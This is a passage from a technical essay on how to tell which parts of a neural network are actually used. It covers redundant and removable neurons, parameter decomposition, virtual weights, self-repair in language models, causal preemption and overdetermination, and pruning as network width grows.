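| One working neuron and one switched-off neuron with different incoming weights | 3 | 3 |
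| Two duplicates that share the output | 2 | 2.5 |
| A smaller network with one neuron | 2 | 2 |

Both kinds of surplus lower the count compared with two different working neurons, but neither lowers it to the smaller network's count except in special cases, such as a silent neuron. The theorem is therefore consistent with the tanh examples, where a surplus neuron raised the count. Those examples used a network with one neuron fewer as the baseline, whereas the theorem compares networks of the same size.

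In larger layers, a surplus neuron can free many weights at once. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* shows that one inactive or redundant neuron adds at least m − 1 dimensions to the set of equivalent settings, where m is the width of the narrower neighbouring layer. A surplus neuron between a layer of 50 neurons and a layer of 10 therefore adds at least nine dimensions.

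The theorem does not justify the inference from deletion. A drop in rank shows that the network has a surplus neuron but not which one, and that neuron may be redundant rather than removable. The theorem's conditions are also far from practice. The proof requires an activation function that raises its input to a power r greater than 9·(D(D − 1))^(L − 1), where L is the number of weight matrices and D is the width of the widest layer after the input. With two hidden layers and D = 10, r would have to exceed 72,900. According to the paper, the result may extend to other polynomials but might fail for ReLU. It does fail for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, if their activation functions are polynomials. In those networks the rank never drops unless the output is always 0.

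### Free directions that cut across neurons

Most of the free directions so far involve one neuron or a pair, but on a limited dataset a free direction can involve every neuron in a layer. Suppose three neurons have the following activations on three inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 1 | 3 |

C's activation is always the sum of A's and B's. If all three outgoing weights are 1, the outputs are 2, 2 and 6, and deleting any one neuron changes them. But the outputs stay the same if we raise the outgoing weights of A and B and lower that of C by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the weights become 2, 2 and 0, and the network uses only A and B. If we make the opposite change, the weights become 0, 0 and 2, and the network uses only C. This free direction involves all three neurons equally,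 and at the starting point it gives no reason to call any particular one surplus.

Bushnaq and colleagues show that each such dependence between activations frees as many parameters as there are neurons in the next layer, because the trade can be made separately for each of those neurons. If the activations of 100 neurons vary in only 60 independent ways and the next layer has 50 neurons, then 40 × 50 = 2,000 directions in parameter space are free, even if all 100 neurons respond strongly and none is removable. In coordinates that follow the variation in the data, the weights attached to 40 of the 100 axes have no effect, but each axis is generally a mixture of many neurons.

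Exact dependences among activations are unlikely in a trained network. But when the activations vary very little along an axis, the weights along that axis are approximately free, so this count also depends on the noise scale.

### Splitting the parameters instead of the neurons

If free directions cut across neurons, the parts that a network uses may do so as well. Take a weight matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two simpler matrices:

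| | Rows | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum component | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Difference component | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Stored matrix | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |

For the input (1, 1), we could double or remove the difference component without changing the output. But setting any of the four stored numbers to 0 would change the output, because each number contains a share of both components. The output on this input depends only on the two row sums, so the effective count is 2, and the effective parameters are those sums rather than individual entries. If the data also include (1, −1), all four entries are constrained and the count is 4.

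*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that searches for components like these. Each component has a value for every weight in the network. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible, roughly meaning that it involves few independent directions in few layers. A description that lists every neuron would meet the first requirement perfectly, but Braun and colleagues object that it would be needlessly long and that each of its parts would serve several purposes.

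The method starts with arbitrary components. For each input, it uses derivatives to estimate how strongly each component affects the output, keeps only the most influential ones and runs the network with their sum in place of the original weights. Training then adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the original output. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that uses several neurons in different layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single direction in the space of all parameters would still hold this fact. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on inputs that call for the fact, while removing them would make no difference on other inputs.

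In tests on three small networks whose mechanisms were already known, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One of the networks computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the method found a component for each function. A list of the neurons in use can't be a list of the mechanisms in such a network, because it has more mechanisms than neurons.

The original method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, replaces the estimates from derivatives with learned importance scores and random partial deletions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it works on models that were too difficult for the original method. To save memory, each of its pieces belongs to a single weight matrix and has rank one, the simplest possible form, like the two components above. A mechanism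 that spans several layers is therefore split into several pieces, which someone has to group afterwards.

The 2026 version also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose partial removal does the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to the 24 weight matrices in their four-layer language model. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and about 10,000 were still used anywhere after training. At an average position in a text, the model needed 205 pieces, or 2.1% of those in use. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads, so deleting whole heads would not have isolated it.

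The network needs only a small share of the pieces at any one position, and that share changes from position to position. These figures therefore do not mean that a small part of the network does all the computation. In matrices of these sizes, each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, so the 10,000 active pieces amount to between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices.

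The remaining pieces are not quite dispensable either. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text. With only the pieces that have an importance above 0, the loss is 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Randomly deleting parts of the others gave a loss of 2.84. The deliberate search for harmful combinations did far more damage. The outputs diverged from the original by an average of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust to a search of that length, although they argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. Which pieces count as unneeded therefore depends on how thoroughly someone searches for a harmful combination.

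The method also treats two components as important if they can be removed together but not separately. It would therefore count a zero-sum pair among the needed parts, even though the network computes the same function without it. The rule has some basis, since the intact network does rely on each member to offset the other, but it describes this network's weights rather than the function. Finally, because the method learns from differences between inputs, it would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if they were all in use at every position of every text, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in an online discussion of the work.

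### Connections that nobody stored

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, took a different approach in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They multiplied out the weights of a very small language model, rather than learning new components, to obtain the direct effect of each meaningful unit on each other one. They call these effects virtual weights. For example, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 256 numbers, and it uses another list of 256 numbers to compute the score of each possible next token. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives one virtual weight, the direct effect of the current token on that score.

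Virtual weights can exist without serving any purpose. Suppose a model has to keep three tokens apart in only two dimensions. The best arrangement is three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, which takes six stored numbers. If the model uses the same arrows to compute its scores, the virtual weight from each token to itself is 1 and to each other token is −½. Six of the nine virtual weights are −½ only because three arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. Turner and colleagues call such by-products interference weights if they do nothing or do harm.

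Their model had one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 hidden neurons, and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the hidden neurons with 4,096 units trained to reproduce the layer's output while each responding to a narrower range of inputs. A separate correction term accounted for the replacement's error. The expanded version had about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times as many as the stored parameters.

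One of them connects "IN" with "utions". It is the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the next token, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It does little harm in practice, because other parts of the model outvote it. To capture this, Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effectiveness, which estimates how far the output probabilities would move without it. For a weight w that acts directly on the score of a token, effectiveness is the average over the data of

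½ · w² · s² · p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. If s is 1, a weight of 1 on a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125. A weight of 10 on a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.005, which is 25 times less.

The researchers removed virtual weights in order from least to most effective and measured the rise in loss on new text. The trained model's own loss was 3.38 nats.

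| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

So the researchers could remove the great majority of virtual weights with little loss in performance. But when they kept only 1% of them, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance got much worse.

They also found no natural cutoff between effective and ineffective weights. Among the weights from "IN", effectiveness varied by ten orders of magnitude without a gap. The sign of a weight's effect did not provide a cutoff either. Turner and colleagues call a weight helpful if removing it raises the average loss. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. Applied to the whole model, 48% would be about 158 million helpful weights, or about 54 times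 the number of stored parameters. Many of these effects are tiny and some are statistically uncertain, but even 90% of the total benefit takes an estimated 8 million weights (2.4% of the model), and 99% takes 45 million (13.6%).

Removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any change in the stored weights, so the "70% removable" result doesn't show that 70% of the model's parameters are unused. In the example with three arrows, no choice of the six stored numbers turns a single −½ into 0 and leaves the other eight virtual weights as they were. The 158 million helpful connections are not independent of one another either, because they all derive from the model's 2.9 million parameters, and the effective count can't exceed 2.9 million. Effectiveness is also a quadratic measure, like the Hessian, and Turner and colleagues don't claim that it captures the finer structure behind the learning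 coefficient.

The idea of a true set is problematic because the result depends on what counts as a member. If the members are stored weights, the ReLU neuron shows that one effective parameter can be spread over two of them, with no basis for choosing one over the other. If they are learned components, the set changes with the input and the severity of the test. If they are virtual weights, the useful members outnumber the parameters, and the size of the set depends on a threshold that cannot be derived from the data.

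A better list could still exist. Turner and colleagues suspect that their model looks dense because of the units they chose, some of which still respond to several unrelated things, and that different units might leave far fewer helpful connections. They would know they had found such units if they could discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful. Such a sharp division would give real support to the idea of a true set, although its members would still not be numbers that the network stores.

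## Neurons that stand in for one another

Step 2 of the argument says that a part whose deletion changes nothing did no work. A circuit with two neurons is enough to refute this. The input s is either 0 or 1. The main neuron has activation a = s, and a backup neuron reads both s and a:

g = ReLU(1.5s − 2a − 0.5)

The output is a + g. The table shows what happens when one or both activations are set to zero.

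| Circuit | Output at s = 0 | a at s = 1 | g at s = 1 | Output at s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without g | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron is removable with a tolerance of zero, but in the intact circuit the main neuron supplies the whole output. The backup is silent on both inputs because the weight of −2 on a keeps it switched off. Its parameters are therefore unconstrained, like those of the silent ReLU neurons described earlier. Changing the main neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output at s = 1 to 0.9, so the intact circuit uses the main neuron even though it is removable.

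Step 4 fails as well. Whichever neuron an investigator deletes first, the main one or the backup, they have to keep the other. Two investigators who start with different neurons therefore end up with sets that have no parameter in common.

With a single hidden layer, the order of such deletions makes no difference. But here g takes a's output as input, so g is in a later layer, and deleting a changes that input. Language models have dozens of layers that take input from earlier ones.

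The backup also works only if a disappears completely. Halving a's activation at s = 1 makes the ReLU's input exactly 0, so g stays at 0 and the output falls to 0.5. Mean deletion has the same effect if the two inputs are equally common, so it detects a dependence that zero deletion misses.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers of causation know the same problem. David Lewis's "Causation" (1973) made precise an idea David Hume put forward in 1748. On Lewis's definition, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C did not. Interpretability researchers rely on this idea when they delete a component and look for a change in the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that these researchers often take the idea for granted and overlook its known difficulties.

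One difficulty is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect but another would have produced it if the first had been absent. Philosophers illustrate such cases with diagrams of simplified neurons that either fire or don't. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives an example with neurons labelled Gen, Maj and Pvt, for a general, a major and a private. Both officers give an order and the private obeys. Intuitively, the general's order is the cause, but without it the private would have obeyed the major's. In the backup circuit, a corresponds to the general and g to the major, except that g doesn't fire while a is present.

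According to Mueller, Lewis did not require an effect to depend directly on its cause, and also counted a chain of dependences. This gives the right answer for the backup circuit. Let d be the contribution that reaches the output from a. If a were 0, d would be 0. If d were missing but a still kept g switched off, the output would be 0. The output therefore depends on d, and d depends on a, so a is a cause of the output. The backup is not a cause, because it never fires.

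But defining causes by chains of dependence can also include too much. Mueller repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. In a network, a neuron might add x to the output and also make a later neuron subtract x. Two chains connect the neuron to the output, but its activation doesn't change the result.

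Overdetermination is a different difficulty. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that the term usually covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. Suppose two neurons both have activation s, and the output is

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

At s = 1 both neurons are active. The output is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 if both are deleted. Deleting one of the duplicate neurons halved the output, but deleting either of these alone has no effect, because the output can't rise above 1. Tracing a chain doesn't help, since the output doesn't depend on the contribution of either neuron alone. Mueller warns that deletion tests will systematically miss causes like these.

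### If "used" means "needed"

A defender of the deletion test could reply that "used" should mean "needed". That definition is sensible for an engineer who wants a smaller network. The engineer can remove the main neuron as long as the backup stays, and it doesn't matter which of them was active before.

By this definition, however, the backup circuit has no used neurons, because neither neuron is needed. Yet the circuit's output follows its input perfectly. Step 4 requires the used parameters to reproduce the network's function, and an empty set can't do that.

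The defender could say instead that the pair is needed as a group, but then the silent backup counts as used just as much as the neuron that supplies the output. Whether a neuron is needed also depends on what else is in the network. The main neuron is needed when the circuit has no backup. Adding one makes the main neuron dispensable, even though its weights, its activations and its contribution to every output stay the same. The network still uses the main neuron, just as someone who opens a door with a key has used that key even if there is another one in the drawer.

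### Self-repair in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found similar backups in GPT-2 small, so these objections aren't limited to invented circuits. It studied the task that Li and Janson later used, in which the model has to finish a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three attention heads, called name movers, did most to raise the right name's score, but deleting all three lowered its lead over the other name by only 5%. Some heads that had contributed only slightly became the main contributors. Heads that had lowered the right name's score lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it.

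*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of compensation, now usually called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and deleted one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They compared the direct and total effects of each deletion. The *direct effect* is how much the model's output changes if every other component keeps its original value. The *total effect* is how much it changes if later components can respond. In the backup circuit at s = 1, deleting a has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.

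McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, since a deletion can also disrupt later layers. After they deleted an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

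This model was trained without dropout, which had been proposed as an explanation for such compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any of them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. They also ask whether an answer should be attributed to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed, and suggest that theories of actual causation may help.

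Deleting a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deleted single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary text from their training data. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and deleting it lowers that score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. In some cases the score rose after the deletion.

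Part of this self-repair came from rescaling rather than from any other head or neuron. Before a model computes its scores, it divides its final vector of activations by a measure of the vector's length. Suppose the vector has a component of 3 in the direction of the correct word and 4 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A head that contributes 0.5 of the 3 has a direct effect of 0.5/5 = 0.1. Deleting that head leaves components of 2.5 and 4 and a length of about 4.72, so the score falls to about 0.53. The drop is 0.07 instead of 0.1 because the remaining components are divided by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they describe the figure as a rough indication.

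They also traced some self-repair to individual neurons. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, at least one last-layer neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In another model, the neuron that ranked most often among the ten strongest compensators did so for only 16% of words.

Rushing and Nanda suggest one possible reason for backups, which is that several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. Philosophers would call this preemption. Rushing and Nanda point out that the "backup" heads in GPT-2 small copy names on other kinds of text, so they do more than replace missing heads. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, and some well-known types of head do not seem to have backups.

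### Counterweights instead of backups

Many of the neurons that compensated in Rushing and Nanda's experiments had been lowering the correct word's score before anything was deleted. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which one component adds x to a score and a later component, which takes the first one's output as input, subtracts 0.7x. Deleting the first component lowers the score by only 0.3x, because the later one then subtracts nothing. The following compares this example, with x = 1, to the backup circuit.

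| | Backup | Opposing component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact output | 1 | 0.3 |
| Output without the main component | 1 | 0 |
| Direct effect of the deletion | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect of the deletion | 0 | 0.3 |
| The other component's contribution before the deletion | 0 | −0.7 |
| The other component's contribution after the deletion | 1 | 0 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works as the right-hand column describes. On this view, deletion releases an opposition that was already there rather than activating a reserve component.

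Deletion alone can't settle this, because it compares only two values of a component. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

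They describe each change to a core neuron as a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its value from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is midway between the two. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, λ = 0 sets it to 3. Setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to λ = −1.5, which is beyond its value for the opposite verdict, so deleting the neuron this way would do more than remove its signal.

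Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other components contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. To measure a component's contribution, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, after giving the core neuron the corresponding dose there too, and recorded how far the verdict weakened. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose the law

E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the contribution, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed coupling. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2 at λ = −1. Someone who compared only the first two figures might conclude that the component had switched sides to make up for the loss. But it follows the same straight line throughout.

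The researchers tested 81 directions downstream of the core neurons, each either a single neuron or a fixed combination of activations in an attention head or MLP block. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly failed the statistical test. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

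The backup circuit would fail this test, because g stays at 0 as a falls from 1 to 0.5 and starts to rise only when a drops below 0.5. Both kinds of compensation are present in the weights before any deletion, since deletion doesn't change g's weights either. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence that many compensating components are already active in the intact model and respond in proportion to the core.

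The evidence does not show that all self-repair works this way. It comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single position. The researchers chose the directions because they raise or lower the scores of words connected with truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 does not describe networks in general. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, and the researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could affect followed the law, all of them as counterweights.

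The distinction matters for step 2. A counterweight already opposes the component in the intact network, so deleting the component changes the output by 0.3, which is the correct net difference even though it understates the component's direct contribution. With a backup, the intact output includes the main neuron's full contribution, but deleting that neuron leaves the output unchanged. If most self-repair comes from counterweights, deletion tests are less misleading than the backup circuit suggests. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer may depend on which mechanism produces the self-repair.

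### Why single results do not add up

Researchers usually want to know what a group of neurons does, not just one. They may estimate this by deleting the neurons one at a time and adding up the damage. The table shows how this estimate can be wrong. Each circuit outputs 1 when intact and 0 when both of its neurons are deleted.

| Circuit | Damage without the first neuron | Damage without the second | Sum | Damage without both |
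| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each neuron contributes ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Main neuron and backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain, where the second neuron copies the first and alone feeds the output | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the individual damages. It is 0 for the independent neurons, 1 for the backup circuit and −1 for the chain.

Attention heads in GPT-2 small can interact strongly. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) deleted whole groups of heads by replacing their outputs with their means on the task with two names. Deleting the three main name movers lowered the right name's lead by 0.463, and deleting the eight backup heads lowered it by 0.350. These effects add up to 0.813, but deleting both groups lowered the lead by 1.869. The backup heads look fairly unimportant until the main heads are deleted, when they matter much more.

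Two other heads in this model act against names that earlier heads have begun to copy. Averaged over eight versions of the prompt, deleting these two raised the right name's lead by 2.270, while deleting the main name-mover heads lowered it by 0.304. If these effects simply added, deleting both groups would raise the lead by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. Without the main heads, the opposing heads have much less to oppose, as the counterweight account would predict.

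Adding up the effects of separate changes can also predict their combined effect well. In a test of when Qwen-2.5-7B refuses a request, Erramilli rescaled these sums to predict the effects of unseen combinations. The predictions explained 98% of the variation, and including terms for interactions between pairs of changes did not detectably improve them.

If neurons back each other up, deleting them together does more damage than the sum of deleting each one alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov deleted groups of features, which are learned combinations of activations rather than neurons. Deleting two related features had about 74% of the summed effect on later features, and deleting three had about 59%. Kendiukhov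 calls this redundancy because the features overlap in what they do, but parts of a chain would also give ratios below 100%, and they can't stand in for one another.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) present evidence that individual neurons can substitute for one another. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts. After "an", one group of six neurons in six different layers raises the scores of words that begin with a vowel. Zeroing these six in the otherwise intact model changed most predictions after "an" substantially. For example, the top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial".

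The researchers then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They had already zeroed every other hidden neuron in those six layers, apart from four that matter on a large share of prompts. For each combination, they measured the average divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact model's. The code before each colon below is the neuron's layer.

| Neurons removed from the group | Average divergence |
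| --- | --- |
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| All except L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

When L14:11888 is the only one of the six neurons left, it lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But if the other five are present, removing it makes hardly any difference. It differs from the main neuron in the backup circuit because it has no single substitute. Two other members, L5:3846 and L12:14182, can together keep the divergence down to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues describe the pattern as "redundant voting", with unequal votes. In the philosophers' terms, this is closer to overdetermination than to preemption.

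The increases in divergence from the single deletions add up to about 0.06 at most, but removing all six neurons together raises it by 4.5. Part of this gap arises because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the scores. Even if each neuron shifted the scores equally and independently, removing six would raise the divergence far more than six times as much as removing one. The gap therefore overstates how much the neurons compensate for one another, but it still shows that six deletions that are harmless individually can be very harmful together.

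The table also describes a stripped-down model. The intact model has thousands of other neurons in the same layers, so deleting a single neuron there could have a different effect. The researchers chose the 100 prompts from those on which the group had already passed their tests. Not every group is redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

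### Separate groups that change the same answer

Different groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer even if none of them acts as a backup. Yavuz shows this in a second study, on questions that take two steps to answer. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This made the models favour the intermediate name over the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small language models. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

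Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer. In many cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone:

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

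An investigator who stopped at the first set of neurons sufficient to change the answer could report four neurons as the ones responsible, and another investigator could report four different ones. Both sets can change the answer, but neither is the only set that can.

These subsets need not stand in for each other. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2, and changing any one of four neurons lowers the lead by 1.1. If the effects add up, changing any two neurons lowers the lead by 2.2 and changes the answer. So the first and second neurons are one sufficient pair, and the third and fourth are another. Changing only one neuron doesn't change the answer, so each of the four would pass a test that checks only the preferred answer.

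Yavuz's measurements roughly fit this picture. Adding up the single effects and multiplying by about 0.8 predicted the effects of the subsets fairly well, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed an interaction above the threshold Yavuz set. Separate subsets were also more common when the model's lead was small, appearing in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. The experiment also gave neurons new values rather than deleting them, so it shows which neurons can push the answer towards Simba, but not necessarily which ones the model uses to arrive at Scar.

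### Joint tests and averages

Deleting neurons in groups can help detect neurons that stand in for one another, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Forty neurons have about a trillion subsets. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons, which form about 103 million pairs. Testing every pair would still miss a neuron with two independent backups, because all three would have to be deleted together.

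Researchers can take fewer measurements by changing many components at once and working out which separate and joint effects best explain the results. Erramilli tried this on an artificial system with 64 components, which has 2,080 possible effects if each component and each pair counts as one. Only four were real, and the method found them with 64 to 72 measurements, whereas testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016. The method saves this much only if few of the possible effects matter, and researchers have to include larger groups explicitly if backups involve more than two components.

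Another response is to average each neuron's effect over different combinations of the other neurons. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the result of a joint effort among its participants. To apply it to a network, one deletes all the neurons, restores them one at a time and credits each with the change it makes. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. In the backup circuit, whichever neuron is restored first brings back the output and gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each neuron comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

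This corrects one fault of single deletions, which gave both neurons 0. The values also always add up to the joint effect of all the neurons, however they interact. For large groups, an investigator can estimate the values from a random sample of orders. But most of the tests use networks with many parts missing, and how those networks behave may reveal little about the intact one.

The average also hides the circuit's structure. Both Shapley values are ½ in the circuit where each neuron contributes ½, and also in the chain, where restoring one neuron has no effect until the other is restored too. All three circuits therefore receive the same scores, though they respond quite differently to single deletions.

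The Shapley value also cannot show that the main neuron was active and the backup silent. The circuit works with either neuron and fails only when both are removed, so swapping a and g leaves the complete list of deletion results unchanged. Any score calculated from that list alone, without using the neurons' labels, must be the same for both. Telling them apart requires other evidence from the circuit. For example, removing a while holding g at its original value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Even this test shows no effect for the overdetermined pair, because the output stays at 1 when either neuron is removed and the other is held at its original value.

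## How much of a trained network can be deleted, and what the tests miss

Researchers can delete a large part of many trained networks with little loss of accuracy. How much they can delete depends on the network's width, how thoroughly it was trained and how strict the test is. In *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Casper, Boix and colleagues studied the effect of width in image classifiers. Casper and colleagues published a version with revised measurements in 2021. The networks are old, but the experiments are still useful because the researchers looked for both removable and redundant neurons.

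### From a quarter to four times the standard width

The researchers trained each network at several widths, from a quarter to four times the standard number of neurons per layer, without changing the number of layers.

| Data | Networks |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes | A scaled-down AlexNet, ResNet56 |
| ImageNet, about a million training photographs | ResNet18, Inception-v3 |
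| Artificial inputs of 10 or 10,000 unrelated numbers | One hidden layer, with 128 neurons at standard width |

They didn't have the hardware to train the whole of Inception-v3 above its standard width, so they widened a single layer instead. In every case, test accuracy stayed the same or improved as width increased.

The researchers measured removability by deleting neurons at random and checking how many test images kept their label. They then estimated how many neurons could be deleted before more than 20% of the labels changed. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. If 40 directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 neurons, the other 60 neurons count as redundant.

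Both methods produce a count of neurons, not a list of them. They also count differently in convolutional layers, where a neuron applies the same weights at many positions in the image. The removability test counted each position as a separate neuron, while the redundancy test counted all the positions as one.

Casper and colleagues summarise the results with a gain g, the factor by which the number of surplus neurons grows when the width doubles. If g = 2, the share of surplus neurons stays constant, as they argue it should in an untrained network with random weights. In the trained networks, g was above 2 for both kinds of surplus, except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and removability in ResNet56 trained on random labels.

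A gain slightly above 2 has a large effect over several doublings. The table shows an invented layer in which 60 of 100 neurons are removable at first and the gain, g, is always 2.2.

| Width | Neurons | Removable | Not removable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¼ | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| ½ | 200 | 132 | 68 |
| 1 | 400 | 290 | 110 |
| 2 | 800 | 639 | 161 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,406 | 194 |

As the network widens, the removable share of its neurons rises from 60% to 88%, but the number that are not removable also grows almost fivefold. Casper and colleagues found that this number grew in all their networks, so a wide network is not just a narrow one with idle neurons added.

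### Starting weights and the kind of surplus

The same architecture can develop mostly removable neurons or mostly redundant ones, depending on its random initial weights. Casper and colleagues compared three common rules for setting the variance of these weights in AlexNet. The last column shows each rule applied to a layer of 192 neurons that takes input from 384.

| Rule | Variance | Standard deviation in this layer |
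| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | 1/inputs | 0.051 |
| Glorot | 2/(inputs + neurons) | 0.059 |
| He | 2/inputs | 0.072 |

With the Glorot rule, wider networks kept more of their labels after losing a given share of neurons, while correlations between neurons rose only slightly. With the He rule, wider networks didn't consistently withstand deletion better, but their neurons became much more correlated. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve made little difference, so the distribution's variance seems to matter more than its shape.

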